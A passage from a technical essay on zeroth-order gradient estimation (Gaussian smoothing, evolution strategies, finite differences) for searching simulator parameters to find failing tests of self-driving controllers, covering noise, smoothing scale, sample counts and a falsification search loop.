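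Their experiments involve training controllers rather than testing them, but the landscapes are similar. In one task, the goal is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. First-order descent stalled where the objective was flat, while descent on sampled scores reached the minimum. In a tennis task with 21 policy parameters, the policy trained with the first-order method still missed many balls, while the one trained with the score-based method learned to return them. The researchers conclude that the choice of estimator can affect both which minimum an optimiser reaches and how fast it gets there.

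Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) narrow this conclusion in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*. They reran the original tasks and confirmed the bias near collisions and friction thresholds, but found that stiffness caused variance instead of bias when one body pushed another through a stiff contact. They also trained standard simulated robots, making the contacts 10 times stiffer for one robot and 50 times stiffer for another. On these robots, weighting the two estimators by their measured variances at each time step worked well without a check for jumps. Contact alone is therefore no reason to discard derivatives. The case for discarding them is much clearer when a perception system contains a threshold, as in the fog example.

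A tester with a differentiable simulator could use the check that Onoda and colleagues propose for mixing the estimators. The check compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the derivatives. If the scores vary much more than a smooth function with those derivatives would allow, the method uses only the scores. The fog example has this mismatch, since its scores are 10 m and 2 m but its derivatives are all zero.

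### Simulator noise sets a lower limit

Repeated rollouts of the same test often give different scores, for instance because the simulator adds sensor noise. If this noise has variance τ² and is independent between rollouts, the difference within an antithetic pair has noise variance 2τ². The estimator multiplies that difference by ε/(2σ), and each component of ε has an average square of 1. The noise that one pair adds to each coordinate of the gradient therefore has variance

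$$\frac{2\tau^2}{4\sigma^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and averaging over N pairs divides this by N.

For the braking car with τ = 0.5 m and σ = 0.2, the fog slope is −9.7, and the noise from one pair has a standard deviation of 1.8. At σ = 0.05, the slope shrinks to −0.02 while the noise rises to 7.1, so it would take roughly 109,000 pairs to bring the noise down to the size of the slope.

Noise also sets a lower limit on σ where the score is smooth. For a slope g, the two tests of a typical pair differ by about 2σg, while the noise in that difference is about √2 τ. The signal exceeds the noise once σ is larger than τ/(√2 g), which is 0.03 for the car's speed slope of 12. Below that, the measured difference is mostly noise. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017), Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley explain that training a simulated humanoid to walk was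 so noisy that they had little choice but to use a larger σ.

A tester who controls the simulator's random seed can reduce τ itself by using the same seed for both tests of a pair, which cancels the noise to the extent that it affects both runs alike. Averaging several runs of each test also reduces τ, but using the same rollouts to test new directions reduces the simulator noise in the gradient just as much and explores more of the space. Some of the error may be numerical, from a coarse time step. A finer step reduces this error but takes more computation per rollout, and Gasnikov and colleagues recommend minimising the total time in such cases instead of the number of queries.

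Simulator noise gives little reason to keep σ small, though there are other reasons. As σ grows beyond a, the cliff's slope shrinks, but the noise shrinks faster. The fog slope is five and a half times the noise from one pair at σ = 0.2 and almost nine times at σ = 1.

### What a wide search averages away

One reason is that 62% of the draws at σ = 1 have impossible fog levels, as the table shows. If the tester replaces these with the nearest allowed test, most of the rollouts have a fog level of exactly 0 or 1. With several parameters, a wide Gaussian also produces physically impossible combinations, such as a pedestrian who starts inside a parked car. The scores from these combinations still enter the average and can pull the search towards failures that no real car will encounter.

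The other reason is that averaging hides narrow failures. Suppose the delay rose only for fog between 0.60 and 0.62, perhaps because the network confuses that degree of haze with something else. The delay would jump up at one edge of this band and back down at the other, so the two contributions to the smoothed slope would nearly cancel. At a fog level of 0.4 with σ = 0.2, the combined slope is about −1, a tenth of the slope towards the original threshold. The problem is worse when a failure is narrow in several parameters. Even with the search centred on a failure that spans 0.02 in each of three parameters, only about one draw in 16,000 would hit it at this σ.

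A wide search may even prefer a region with no failures. Consider two places in a one-parameter test space:

- a broad valley of near misses, where every test scores 0.5 m
- a failure 0.02 wide with a score of −5 m, surrounded by tests that score 10 m

With σ = 0.1, only 8% of the draws around the failure hit it, and J there is 8.8 m. J in the valley is 0.5 m, so a search that minimises J settles in the valley and never reports a failure. With σ = 0.01, J at the failure falls to −0.2 m, which is lower than J in the valley, so minimising J now favours the failure.

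Lehman and colleagues showed this preference on two-dimensional landscapes. They searched for the highest fitness, which corresponds to the most dangerous test in a search for failures, and compared evolution strategies at several fixed scales with ordinary finite differences.

On a path that narrowed as fitness rose, the search with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too much of its distribution fell off the sides. Smaller scales got further, and finite differences followed the path to its end. On a slope interrupted by small peaks, the ranking reversed. The search with σ = 0.16 passed over the peaks and reached the best region. The search with σ = 0.048 moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last one, and the search with σ = 0.002 never left the first.

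A third landscape contained a flat gap with no fitness and a region of higher fitness beyond it. With σ = 0.18, the search crossed the gap, but it stayed put in a control version with nothing on the other side. Finite differences with enough momentum also crossed the gap, but they moved into the empty region in the control, because momentum does not depend on what lies ahead. This is the strongest argument for a wide σ in testing, where a safe region may separate the starting test from the dangerous ones. Wide perturbations can sample the other side before the search moves there.

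The fourth landscape was a hill with a small hole at its summit. With σ = 0.16, the search placed its centre in the hole, where fitness was lowest, because most of the surrounding tests scored well. In falsification, the search may similarly centre on a safe test surrounded by failures, so a tester should check every perturbed rollout for a failure, not only the test at the centre.

Lehman and colleagues tested whether the preference holds in high dimensions by comparing walking controllers with about 167,000 weights each. They took ten controllers from each of three training methods, all with similar performance, and measured how much of its reward each kept after random changes to its weights. Controllers from the evolution strategy kept significantly more than those from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The σ of 0.02 used in training came from earlier work, where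 it had been chosen for performance, not robustness.

Although that experiment perturbed the controller and a falsifier perturbs the test, the preference applies to both because it follows from the definition of J. Its strength depends on the shape of the landscape, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether real problems look more like the narrowing path or the row of small peaks.

### Repeatable failures and narrow ones

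For a tester, tolerance to perturbation means that a failure still occurs when the speed is a little lower or the fog a little thinner. Such failures are useful because an engineer can reproduce them on a test track, where nobody can control the fog precisely. They are also more likely to occur outside the simulator, whose inaccuracies act like a small unplanned change to the test. And if nearby tests are about equally common in operation, a failure that covers more of the parameter space will happen more often.

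The last argument depends on the choice of parameters. A failure that occurs only between 49 and 51 km/h covers a tiny part of the speed range, but where the limit is 50 km/h, many drivers spend most of their time at those speeds. A camera blinded by the sun at one height above the horizon would fail on every clear day. Both failures are narrow in x but common on the road, and a search with a wide σ would tend to miss them. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing parameters that give common conditions a larger share of the range, for instance by replacing speed with its percentile among real drivers.

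A controller may also have many narrow failures that are each unlikely but together pose a serious risk. There is some reason to worry about this in learned controllers, because image classifiers, which are also learned, fail on tiny, carefully chosen changes to their inputs. A wide σ is therefore reasonable for finding a failure worth debugging but poor for showing that no failures exist.

### Choosing and adapting σ

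Different parameters usually need different scales. In the braking example, speed acts smoothly and any σ above the noise limit works, while fog needs a σ of around 0.2. Giving each parameter its own scale σⱼ changes the antithetic estimator only slightly. The tester runs x ± Dε, where D is the diagonal matrix of the scales, and computes component j as

$$\hat g_j = \frac{1}{2N\sigma_j} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(s(x + D\varepsilon_i) - s(x - D\varepsilon_i)\big)\, \varepsilon_{ij}$$

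This is a special case of the formula that Jordana and colleagues give for a Gaussian with any covariance matrix. When each parameter has its own scale σⱼ, the simulator noise in component j is τ²/(2σⱼ²) per pair, so raising one parameter's scale reduces the noise only in that component.

Pilot runs can suggest starting values. Testing each of ten parameters at five points across its range, with the others held fixed, takes 50 queries. A sudden change between two neighbouring tests reveals a cliff and roughly how far away it is. This method would miss a cliff that appears only when two parameters change together, and it would need 5,000 queries for a thousand parameters.

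A tester can also start with a large σ and shrink it as the search proceeds. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) explains that a large σ keeps the gradient estimate informative while the search is far from its goal, and a small σ allows precise moves near the end. In a search for failures, the early phase would find a dangerous region and the later phase would look for small failures inside it.

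Shrinking σ does little harm on a smooth score. A bound used in *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (2026) limits the change in J to (σ₁² − σ₂²)L₁d/2 when σ shrinks from σ₁ to σ₂. For the car's speed, going from 0.2 to 0.1 changes J by 3 cm. The timing of the reduction matters much more at a cliff. With the centre at fog 0.55 and σ = 0.1, J is 7.5 m. If the tester reduces σ to 0.02 before the centre has crossed the threshold, J rises to 9.95 m and the slope towards thick fog weakens from −28 to −7. If the centre had been at 0.5, the slope would have dropped to almost zero.

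In *Enabling Long-range Exploration in Minimization of Multimodal Functions*, Zhang, Tran and colleagues (2021) started with a σ five times the width of the search domain and shrank it to 1% of that value. They note that practitioners usually keep σ small because random sampling estimates a wide average poorly in many dimensions. Their method instead smooths the function separately along each of d perpendicular directions, evaluating five fixed points on each. On six benchmark functions with 2,000 variables, it performed best overall against ten alternatives, including CMA-ES. All the methods failed on one function that had no large-scale structure to follow.

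This method is difficult to use with a simulator. It needs 5d queries per step, which is 50 for the transmission benchmark but 10,000 for the 2,000-variable functions. With σ at five times the allowed range, four of the five points on each line would be impossible tests. Fixed points also give inaccurate slopes where the score jumps. In the fog example with σ = 0.2, they give a slope of −13.3 instead of −9.7.

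*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) describes schedules for reducing σ as effective in practice but sensitive to how fast σ shrinks, and as needing extra computation when the search has to run to completion at each scale. Some newer methods update σ and x together in a single loop. Others keep σ fixed and transform the score before smoothing it, so that extreme values count for more.

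A transformation like this would change the outcome in the example with the broad valley. Suppose the tester maximises the average of e^(−s), with s in metres, at σ = 0.1. The valley of near misses scores 0.6 and the narrow failure scores 11.8, so the real failure ranks higher even though σ hasn't shrunk. But almost all of the 11.8 comes from the 8% of draws that hit the failure. With few rollouts, the estimate varies widely depending on whether any of them hit it.

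The full version of NES also learns σ from the same rollouts. Low safety scores increase σ when they come from draws more than one standard deviation from the centre, and decrease it when they come from closer draws. In the braking example, this works well once some draws land past the cliff. When the search starts at fog 0.4 with σ = 0.2, all the low scores come from distant draws, so σ grows. After the centre has moved into thick fog, low scores surround it and σ shrinks. But if σ starts at 0.05, almost no draws reach thick fog, so the update has no low scores to use.

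Starting with a very large σ is safer with the natural gradient because, as Wierstra and colleagues point out, a large initial σ makes every update tiny under the plain gradient. Learning σ weakens the search's bias toward repeatable failures, because the distribution can shrink to fit a narrow failure region. Lehman and colleagues expected that adapting σ would change this bias but left the size of the effect to future work.

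Gasnikov and colleagues describe a recent method that sets σ, the step size and the number of samples automatically from the observed scores, but its guarantees cover only convex functions. When a controller's failure landscape is unknown, a simple alternative is to run a few separate searches at different fixed scales. Three searches at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 need three times as many rollouts as one, but they can run in parallel, and the tester doesn't have to guess the distance to the cliff.

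## How many samples a useful gradient needs

Each antithetic pair measures the slope of the score along one random direction. A test with d parameters has d independent directions, so a gradient estimate from a few pairs is mostly noise when d is large.

### The error of N pairs

Suppose the score is linear over the region that the perturbations cover, with gradient g. Each pair then contributes (g·ε)ε to the average. Let e be the unit vector along g, u the component of ε along e, and ε⊥ the rest of ε, which is perpendicular to g. The contribution splits into two parts:

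$$(g\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon = \lVert g\rVert\, u^2\, e \;+\; \lVert g\rVert\, u\, \varepsilon_\perp$$

Since u is a standard normal number, u² has mean 1 and variance 2. The first part therefore points along g with the correct average length and a variance of 2‖g‖². The second part averages to zero, but each of its d − 1 coordinates has variance ‖g‖². The variances add up to (d + 1)‖g‖², and averaging N independent pairs divides this by N:

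$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2 = \frac{(d+1)\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{N}$$

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) derive the same formula in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. The formula does not contain σ, so a smaller smoothing scale does not reduce this error.

For a search, the direction of the estimate usually matters more than its length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. On a linear score, it is also the fraction of the largest possible drop that a step of fixed length achieves. The component of the estimate along g averages ‖g‖, and its mean squared length is ‖g‖²(N + d + 1)/N, so

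$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d+1}}$$

| Pairs | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

A cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3(d + 1) pairs, or about ninety with 20 parameters. A cosine of 0.5 takes (d + 1)/3 pairs. The formula slightly overestimates the cosine when N is small. For one pair and 20 parameters, it gives 0.21, while the exact average is 0.18.

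The formula also assumes a simulator without noise. Simulator noise with variance τ² adds dτ²/(2σ²N) to the squared error. This term is the noise per coordinate from the previous section, summed over all d coordinates.

The gradient estimate is less accurate near a sudden drop in the score. Suppose there are 20 parameters and the score is flat apart from one drop, and let g be the gradient of the smoothed score. If σ equals the distance to the drop, the squared error of one pair is 28‖g‖², compared with 21‖g‖² for a linear score. If σ is half that distance, the error rises to 96‖g‖², because few pairs cross the edge and each one that does contributes a large amount. The average of ten pairs then has a cosine of about 0.31 with g, compared with 0.57 for a linear score.

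One-sided queries without a baseline are much worse still. Each contributes an extra s(x)ε/σ to the gradient estimate, which adds d·s(x)²/(σ²N) to the squared error. With 20 parameters, a score of 10 m, σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 12, this adds 200,000/N, while the random directions add only about 3,000/N. Matching the accuracy of ten pairs, which use 20 queries, would take about 670 one-sided queries.

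On a linear score, subtracting s(x) removes the extra term entirely, and one-sided sampling then takes N + 1 queries for N directions, compared with 2N for pairs. Pairs are worth the extra queries when the score curves. If the second derivative is 2 in every parameter, one-sided queries with this baseline add about 106/N to the squared error at d = 20, which is negligible. At d = 1,000 they add about 10 million/N, which is 70 times the error from the random directions.

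### The case for finite differences

Finite differences change one parameter at a time. On a linear score with d parameters, forward differences give the exact gradient from d + 1 queries. For 20 parameters, that is 21 queries. Ten random pairs take 20 queries, but their estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the true gradient.

Berahas and colleagues ask how many random directions are needed to keep the estimate's error below a fraction θ of the length of the gradient g. Their convergence theory for descent with a line search, which tries several step lengths, requires θ below 1/2. Setting the expected squared error equal to θ²‖g‖² gives N = (d + 1)/θ² pairs for d parameters, or about 4d pairs at θ = 1/2. In their simulation of a linear function with 32 parameters, 128 random directions met the requirement only about half the time.

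Their proofs bound this number only loosely. For 20 parameters and 90% reliability, about 31 pairs are necessary and about 28,800 are sufficient. Their measurements, from gradient estimates at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions, are more informative. The table gives the share of estimates with an error below half the gradient's length, using a very small σ and exact function values. Every method in the table uses two queries per direction.

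| Method | Directions | Share accurate enough |
|---|---|---|
| Central finite differences | d | 98.8% |
| Gaussian pairs | d | 6.9% |
| Gaussian pairs | 2d | 17.6% |
| Gaussian pairs | 4d | 52.1% |
| Gaussian pairs | 8d | 87.3% |

With small random errors in the function values and a suitable σ, finite differences still reached 91.5%, against 82.0% for 8d Gaussian pairs.

The Gaussian estimator loses accuracy because its directions overlap, so the average counts what similar directions have in common more than once. A tester with d independent directions could instead use the same rollouts to solve d linear equations for the gradient, which gives the exact answer when the score is linear. Berahas and colleagues show that, for such a score, the Gaussian formula returns this exact answer multiplied by QᵀQ/d, where the rows of Q are the directions. That matrix equals the identity on average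 but not in any one batch. But solving the equations magnifies noise when some directions nearly coincide, and in the noisy tests this method got at most 38% of gradients within the limit.

I think the objection is correct for smooth scores, and a tester with a smooth score and a few dozen parameters should use finite differences.

Many safety scores are not smooth, however, and in the proofs any departure from smoothness counts as a bounded error. For the braking car, the 8 m drop at the fog threshold would be an error of up to 4 m on either side of a smooth curve. The guarantee for forward differences then requires a gradient of at least 16 m per unit. The car's gradient is about 13 m per unit, so the guarantee does not apply.

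Finite differences along the parameters change one parameter at a time, so they also miss a failure that needs two to change together. If each parameter has a threshold one σ away, about 5% of random test pairs include a test that crosses both thresholds. Berahas and colleagues saw a related problem when training controllers on reinforcement-learning tasks. Plain finite differences sometimes got stuck in local optima, and random directions helped the search escape.

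### Rough estimates, parallel runs and flat directions

Defenders of random directions have three replies. One is that descent does not need an accurate gradient. Suppose the score's second derivative is at most L in every direction. A step of −αĝ then lowers the score on average by at least

$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{L}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2\,\frac{N+d+1}{N}$$

The best step size α is N/(L(N + d + 1)), which gives a drop of

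$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{N}{N+d+1}$$

A step along the exact gradient gives a drop of ‖g‖²/(2L), and a step along an estimate achieves a fraction of that drop equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient. With 20 parameters, one pair achieves 1/22 of the exact drop for two queries. Twenty such steps use 40 queries, as many as one round of central differences, and achieve about 91% of its drop. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for descent, but here they save no queries over central differences, and forward differences need only about half as many. This agrees with Nesterov's result that random directions need up to d times as many iterations as gradient descent. Jordana and colleagues report that changing one randomly chosen parameter per step has the same worst case, but on some functions takes no more steps than gradient descent.

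Jordana and colleagues also point out that a tester with many machines can average many samples in the time of one, but finite differences run in parallel just as easily. With 1,000 parameters and 64 machines, central differences take 32 rounds of rollouts to produce one exact gradient. In the same 32 rounds, random search takes 32 steps with 32 pairs each. Each step achieves about 3% of the drop from a step along the exact gradient, so the two methods make about the same progress.

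The last and strongest reply is that in many problems, few directions matter. The calculation above assumes that the score may curve equally in all d directions. If it curves in only k of them and the gradient lies within those k, noise in the other directions does not raise the score, and the fraction becomes N/(N + k + 1). With 1,000 parameters and k = 10, one pair achieves 1/12 of the exact drop instead of 1/1,002. Twelve steps of one pair each, or 24 queries in total, then lower the score about as much as one finite-difference step, which takes about 1,000 queries. The tester does not have to know which directions matter. The cosine is still only 0.03, so in such a problem it badly understates how useful the estimate is.

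Parameters that do not affect the safety score drift at random. The search may therefore return a failing test with hundreds of changed parameters, some at implausible values, leaving the developer to work out which changes caused the failure.

### What very large models show

Fine-tuning a language model without derivatives is an extreme check on this reply. The search perturbs the model's weights instead of a test case, so d is in the billions.

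The idea that few directions matter there is several years old. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that for common pretrained models, tuning a few combinations of parameters worked as well as tuning every parameter. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of billion-parameter models with an evolution strategy and outperformed established reinforcement-learning methods on several measures. They used 30 perturbations per step. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) notes that researchers had long assumed the method needed thousands.

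In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined how this can work. They split each update into a part along the gradient, whose average size does not depend on N or d, and a perpendicular part that is √((d − 1)/N) times as large. For d = 7 billion weights and N = 30 perturbations, the perpendicular part is about 15,000 times as large, so the cosine between the update and the gradient is about 0.00007. Training still steadily improved a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on arithmetic puzzles.

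For much of the training, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the model at the centre, yet the centre improved. This happened because averaging and the step size made the update about 11 times shorter than a typical perturbation in this experiment. The harm from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it was about 120 times smaller for the update. The update's component along the gradient was still half as large as a typical perturbation's, and it pointed towards improvement on average, whereas a perturbation's component is equally likely to point either way.

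Dailey and colleagues tested two simpler alternatives. When they shrank σ until some perturbed models beat the centre, training made much less progress because noise obscured the differences in reward. When they followed only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update, the model improved, but much less than the one trained on the weighted average.

These results fit the idea that only a few directions affect the reward much. If the reward had curved as strongly in all 7 billion directions as along the gradient, the usable step would have been more than 200 million times shorter than with an exact gradient, and 500 steps would have produced no visible improvement. Other work supports the idea more directly. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in reward during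 fine-tuning. *CurvZO* (2026) describes curvature as very uneven across a language model's weights and concentrates its perturbations on a tiny subset of them.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) still uses large populations, and makes them computationally practical with low-rank perturbations. It proves that the resulting updates approach those of ordinary Gaussian perturbations as the number of parameters grows.

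It is uncertain how far this carries over to testing. A pretrained model can already do most of the fine-tuning task, which may be why so many of its weights can change harmlessly. Dailey and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small image classifier that they trained from scratch, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, but that network had many weights (60,000) for a simple task. Simulation tests often contain parameters with little effect. In the transmission benchmark, for example, the throttle settings late in the 50-second run hardly matter for a rule about the first 20 seconds. But if a failure requires ten conditions at once, at least ten directions matter, whichever estimator is used.

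### Getting more from each rollout

**Common random seeds** reduce only the simulator noise. If the two tests in a pair share a seed and their noise has correlation ρ, the noise variance of their difference falls from 2τ² to 2τ²(1 − ρ). For the braking car with τ = 0.5 m and σ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the noise per pair from 1.8 to about 0.56. The correlation can be much lower in traffic, where a small early change may alter which vehicles interact and therefore how the simulator uses its random numbers. *VLA-ZO* (Kim, Kim and Gong, 2026) shares the random draw within each pair when adapting robot controllers, but does not measure the benefit of this separately.

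**Orthogonal directions** remove the overlap that makes Gaussian estimates inaccurate. The tester draws N random directions, then makes them perpendicular and equal in length. On a linear score, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients becomes about √(N/d), which reaches 1 when N = d. With 20 parameters, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for Gaussian directions, and twenty pairs give 1, compared with 0.70. With 1,000 parameters and ten pairs, the gain is almost zero because random directions in a large space are already nearly perpendicular. *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019) shows that using a full set of orthogonal directions is equivalent to solving the linear equations described above, without the risk of magnifying noise. On the reinforcement-learning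 tasks, random orthogonal directions did better than Gaussian ones.

Giving the sampled directions equal lengths, with no other change, lowers the squared error from (d + 1)‖g‖²/N to (d − 1)‖g‖²/N. In the tests on 69 functions, this raised the share of accurate estimates from 52% to 70% with 4d directions.

**Quadrature**, the method from the previous section that evaluates fixed points along d perpendicular lines, needs fewer queries than random sampling if the function is smooth. Zhang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Evolution Strategy with Directional Gaussian Smoothing for Black-box Optimization*, calculate that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d·log(2d/ε²) queries, compared with d‖g‖²/ε² for random sampling. With 20 parameters, a gradient of length 1 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 170 queries against 2,000, ignoring constants. Quadrature smooths along only one line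 at a time, so at a large σ it estimates a different gradient from J's. Because the points are fixed, Zhang and colleagues rotate the lines at random when the estimated gradient becomes small, which helps the search leave a flat spot.

Reusing earlier queries increases the number of directions in each gradient estimate. Qiu and colleagues do this in ZoAR. Suppose each step adds 10 one-sided queries and ZoAR's buffer holds five batches. With 20 parameters and a constant gradient, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients rises from about 0.57 to 0.84. This is a best case, because the gradient changes as the search moves. Ordinary momentum, which averages recent gradient estimates, provides much of the same benefit. Qiu and colleagues report that ZoAR converges faster than other derivative-free methods on synthetic functions, an adversarial attack and language-model fine-tuning. They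 also report that a substantial part of the gain comes from subtracting a baseline, without reusing queries.

**Learned surrogate gradients** take reuse further. Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoGrad*, train a neural network to output a gradient that predicts the difference in score between nearby queries. Any two past queries that are close enough form a training example, so the data grow much faster than the number of queries. Their full method also gives more weight to promising regions and corrects for curvature. On a standard suite of synthetic problems:

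| Method | Average queries to solve | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| EvoGrad², the full method | 44,712 | 94.9% |
| Earlier gradient-learning method | 58,488 | 82.1% |
| CMA-ES restricted to a local region | 53,569 | 74.0% |
| CMA-ES | 71,855 | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement over the earlier method came from the weighting, which on its own solved 91.7% of the problems. The comparison does not include fixed-σ NES. Even the best method used about 45,000 queries, which would take a month on one machine if each rollout lasted a minute. The survey *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (Kimiaei and Kungurtsev, 2025) tested a more modest use of learning, in which a model screens candidates before the resource-intensive evaluation. Screening improved results for the same number of evaluations, but the size of the improvement depended on the solver.

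**Rao-Blackwellization** applies when the simulator runs a slightly different test from the one requested. For example, a tester might request a pedestrian speed of 1.5 m/s, and the simulator might add random variation and log 1.6 m/s. The usual estimator multiplies the score by the requested perturbation. *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2026) uses the logged value instead. This averages over all the requests that could have led to the same test, which removes noise without changing the expected estimate.

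For a linear score with a baseline, the usual squared error is (d + 1 + dν²/σ²)‖g‖²/N, where ν is the standard deviation of the simulator's variation. Using the logged values removes the term with ν. With 20 parameters and ν = σ, this cuts the error from 41‖g‖²/N to 21‖g‖²/N. There is no gain if the simulator runs exactly the requested test, because then ν = 0. Nakashima and Kobayashi also found that the method converged faster in experiments ranging from simple functions to reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

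### Splitting a fixed budget

A tester with a fixed number of rollouts can take many rough steps or a few accurate ones. The formula for the drop per step gives a first estimate of which works better. The table assumes 20 parameters, 1,000 queries, a smooth score and the best step size for each method. Progress is measured in units of the drop in score from one exact gradient step.

| Estimate at each step | Queries per step | Steps | Progress per step | Total progress |
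|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random pair | 2 | 500 | 0.045 | 23 |
| 10 random pairs | 20 | 50 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 50 random pairs | 100 | 10 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Central differences | 40 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Forward differences | 21 | 47 | 1 | 47 |

Among the random methods, using one pair per step makes the most progress per query. Using more pairs reduces progress per query moderately until N approaches d, beyond which most of the extra queries are wasted. If only k directions affect the score, this happens around k instead of d.

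Using more pairs per step makes sense when machines can run in parallel. With 20 machines, a step with ten pairs takes as long as a step with one, so the search finishes in a tenth of the time and still makes about 70% of the progress. A reasonable default is to use as many pairs as the machines can run at once, up to about d.

Larger batches also make the search less sensitive to its settings. With a single pair, the best step is only 1/22 as long as with an exact gradient, and a tester who doesn't know the curvature can easily choose one that is too long. Updates that keep only the sign of each gradient component, as in the attacks by Ilyas and colleagues, also need larger batches, because a wrong sign moves its parameter as far as a correct one. With 100 equally important parameters and ten pairs, only about 62% of the signs are correct.

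Kim and colleagues measured the effect of N on robot controllers that had to cope with a moved camera. Average task success was 48.3% without adaptation, 58.2% with 16 pairs per step and 63.6% with 64 pairs. Returns diminished, since the first 16 pairs added about 10 percentage points and the next 48 added about 5. Each step with 64 pairs uses four times as many evaluations, so these results don't show how best to divide a fixed number of evaluations between more pairs per step and more steps.

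They made the larger number practical by computing the output of the earlier part of the network once and reusing it, since their perturbations affect only the last part. This made adaptation with 64 pairs about 33 times faster. A tester can do something similar when the perturbed parameters take effect late in a rollout. For example, if x describes only a pedestrian who steps out 30 seconds into a 50-second test, the tester can save the simulator's state at 30 seconds and start every perturbed test from there, which cuts the simulated time per test by 60%.

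The tester can also check during the search whether N is large enough, without knowing the true gradient. They split the pairs into two halves and take the cosine between the gradient estimates from each half. For a linear score, the cosine averages about n/(n + d + 1), where n is the number of pairs in each half and d is the number of parameters. With 20 parameters and five pairs in each half, it should be about 0.19. A single value is too noisy to interpret. If the average over a few dozen steps stays near zero, the estimates contain little signal, and the tester needs more pairs, less simulator noise or a different σ.

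## The search loop that turns estimates into failing tests

A gradient estimate gives a direction at one test. To reach a failure, the tester has to estimate, move the test a little and estimate again, usually many times:

1. Choose the test parameters, and rescale each one so that its allowed range runs from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a valid starting test, for example a recorded traffic scene.
3. Draw N random directions ε, and form the tests x + σε and x − σε for each.
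4. Replace any test that the simulator cannot run, or that could not happen in reality, with the nearest valid one.
5. Run the 2N rollouts, and save every test with a negative score.
6. Estimate the gradient from the score differences, and move x downhill.
7. Repeat from step 3. If the scores stop falling, restart from another valid test.
8. When the queries run out, replay the saved failures, trim them and remove duplicates.

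The pseudocode covers steps 2 to 7. The function `valid` returns the nearest valid test, and `clip` keeps every parameter between 0 and 1.

```
failures = [];  queries = 0
while queries + 2*N <= budget:
    x = new_valid_start();  best = infinity;  stalled = 0
    while stalled < patience and queries + 2*N <= budget:
        g = 0;  total = 0
        for i = 1 to N:                      # runs in parallel
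            eps = d standard normal numbers
            a = valid(x + sigma*eps);  b = valid(x - sigma*eps)
            sa = score(a);  sb = score(b)
            if sa < 0: add a to failures
            if sb < 0: add b to failures
            g     = g + (sa - sb) * eps / (2*N*sigma)
            total = total + sa + sb
        queries = queries + 2*N
        if total/(2*N) < best: best = total/(2*N);  stalled = 0
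        else: stalled = stalled + 1
        if length(g) > 0: x = clip(x - alpha * g/length(g))
```

Any perturbed test that fails counts as a failure found, even if the search never moves there. The loop doesn't run x itself, but the average of the 2N scores estimates the smoothed score at x, which is enough to detect a stall. One extra query per round would give s(x).

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes a falsification loop that stops at the first negative score. The loop here continues searching because the first failure may not recur when the tester replays it.

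### Keeping the tests valid

Choosing the parameters well prevents many invalid tests. If x listed another car's position at every tenth of a second, independent perturbations of 0.5 m would make the car jump about at roughly 7 m/s. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), a system for finding failures of self-driving software, instead perturbs the other car's acceleration and steering. A simple vehicle model turns these into a path, so the path is always smooth enough to drive.

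The search starts from recorded traffic. From each recording, it takes the six seconds in which randomly sampled paths for the self-driving car most often hit another vehicle. This selects promising starting tests without running the controller.

Some invalid tests remain, such as paths through a wall. In an antithetic search, discarding one leaves the other test in its pair without a partner. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) reports that discarding invalid tests also works poorly when the constraints are complex. The paper instead penalizes tests that break the constraints, or ranks tests on the constraints before the safety score. A rank-weighted version of NES could use this ranking directly.

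AdvSim uses projection. For each vehicle, it samples 200,000 paths and removes those that leave the road or collide with another road user or the human driver's recorded path. It then replaces each path the search proposes with the closest remaining sample.

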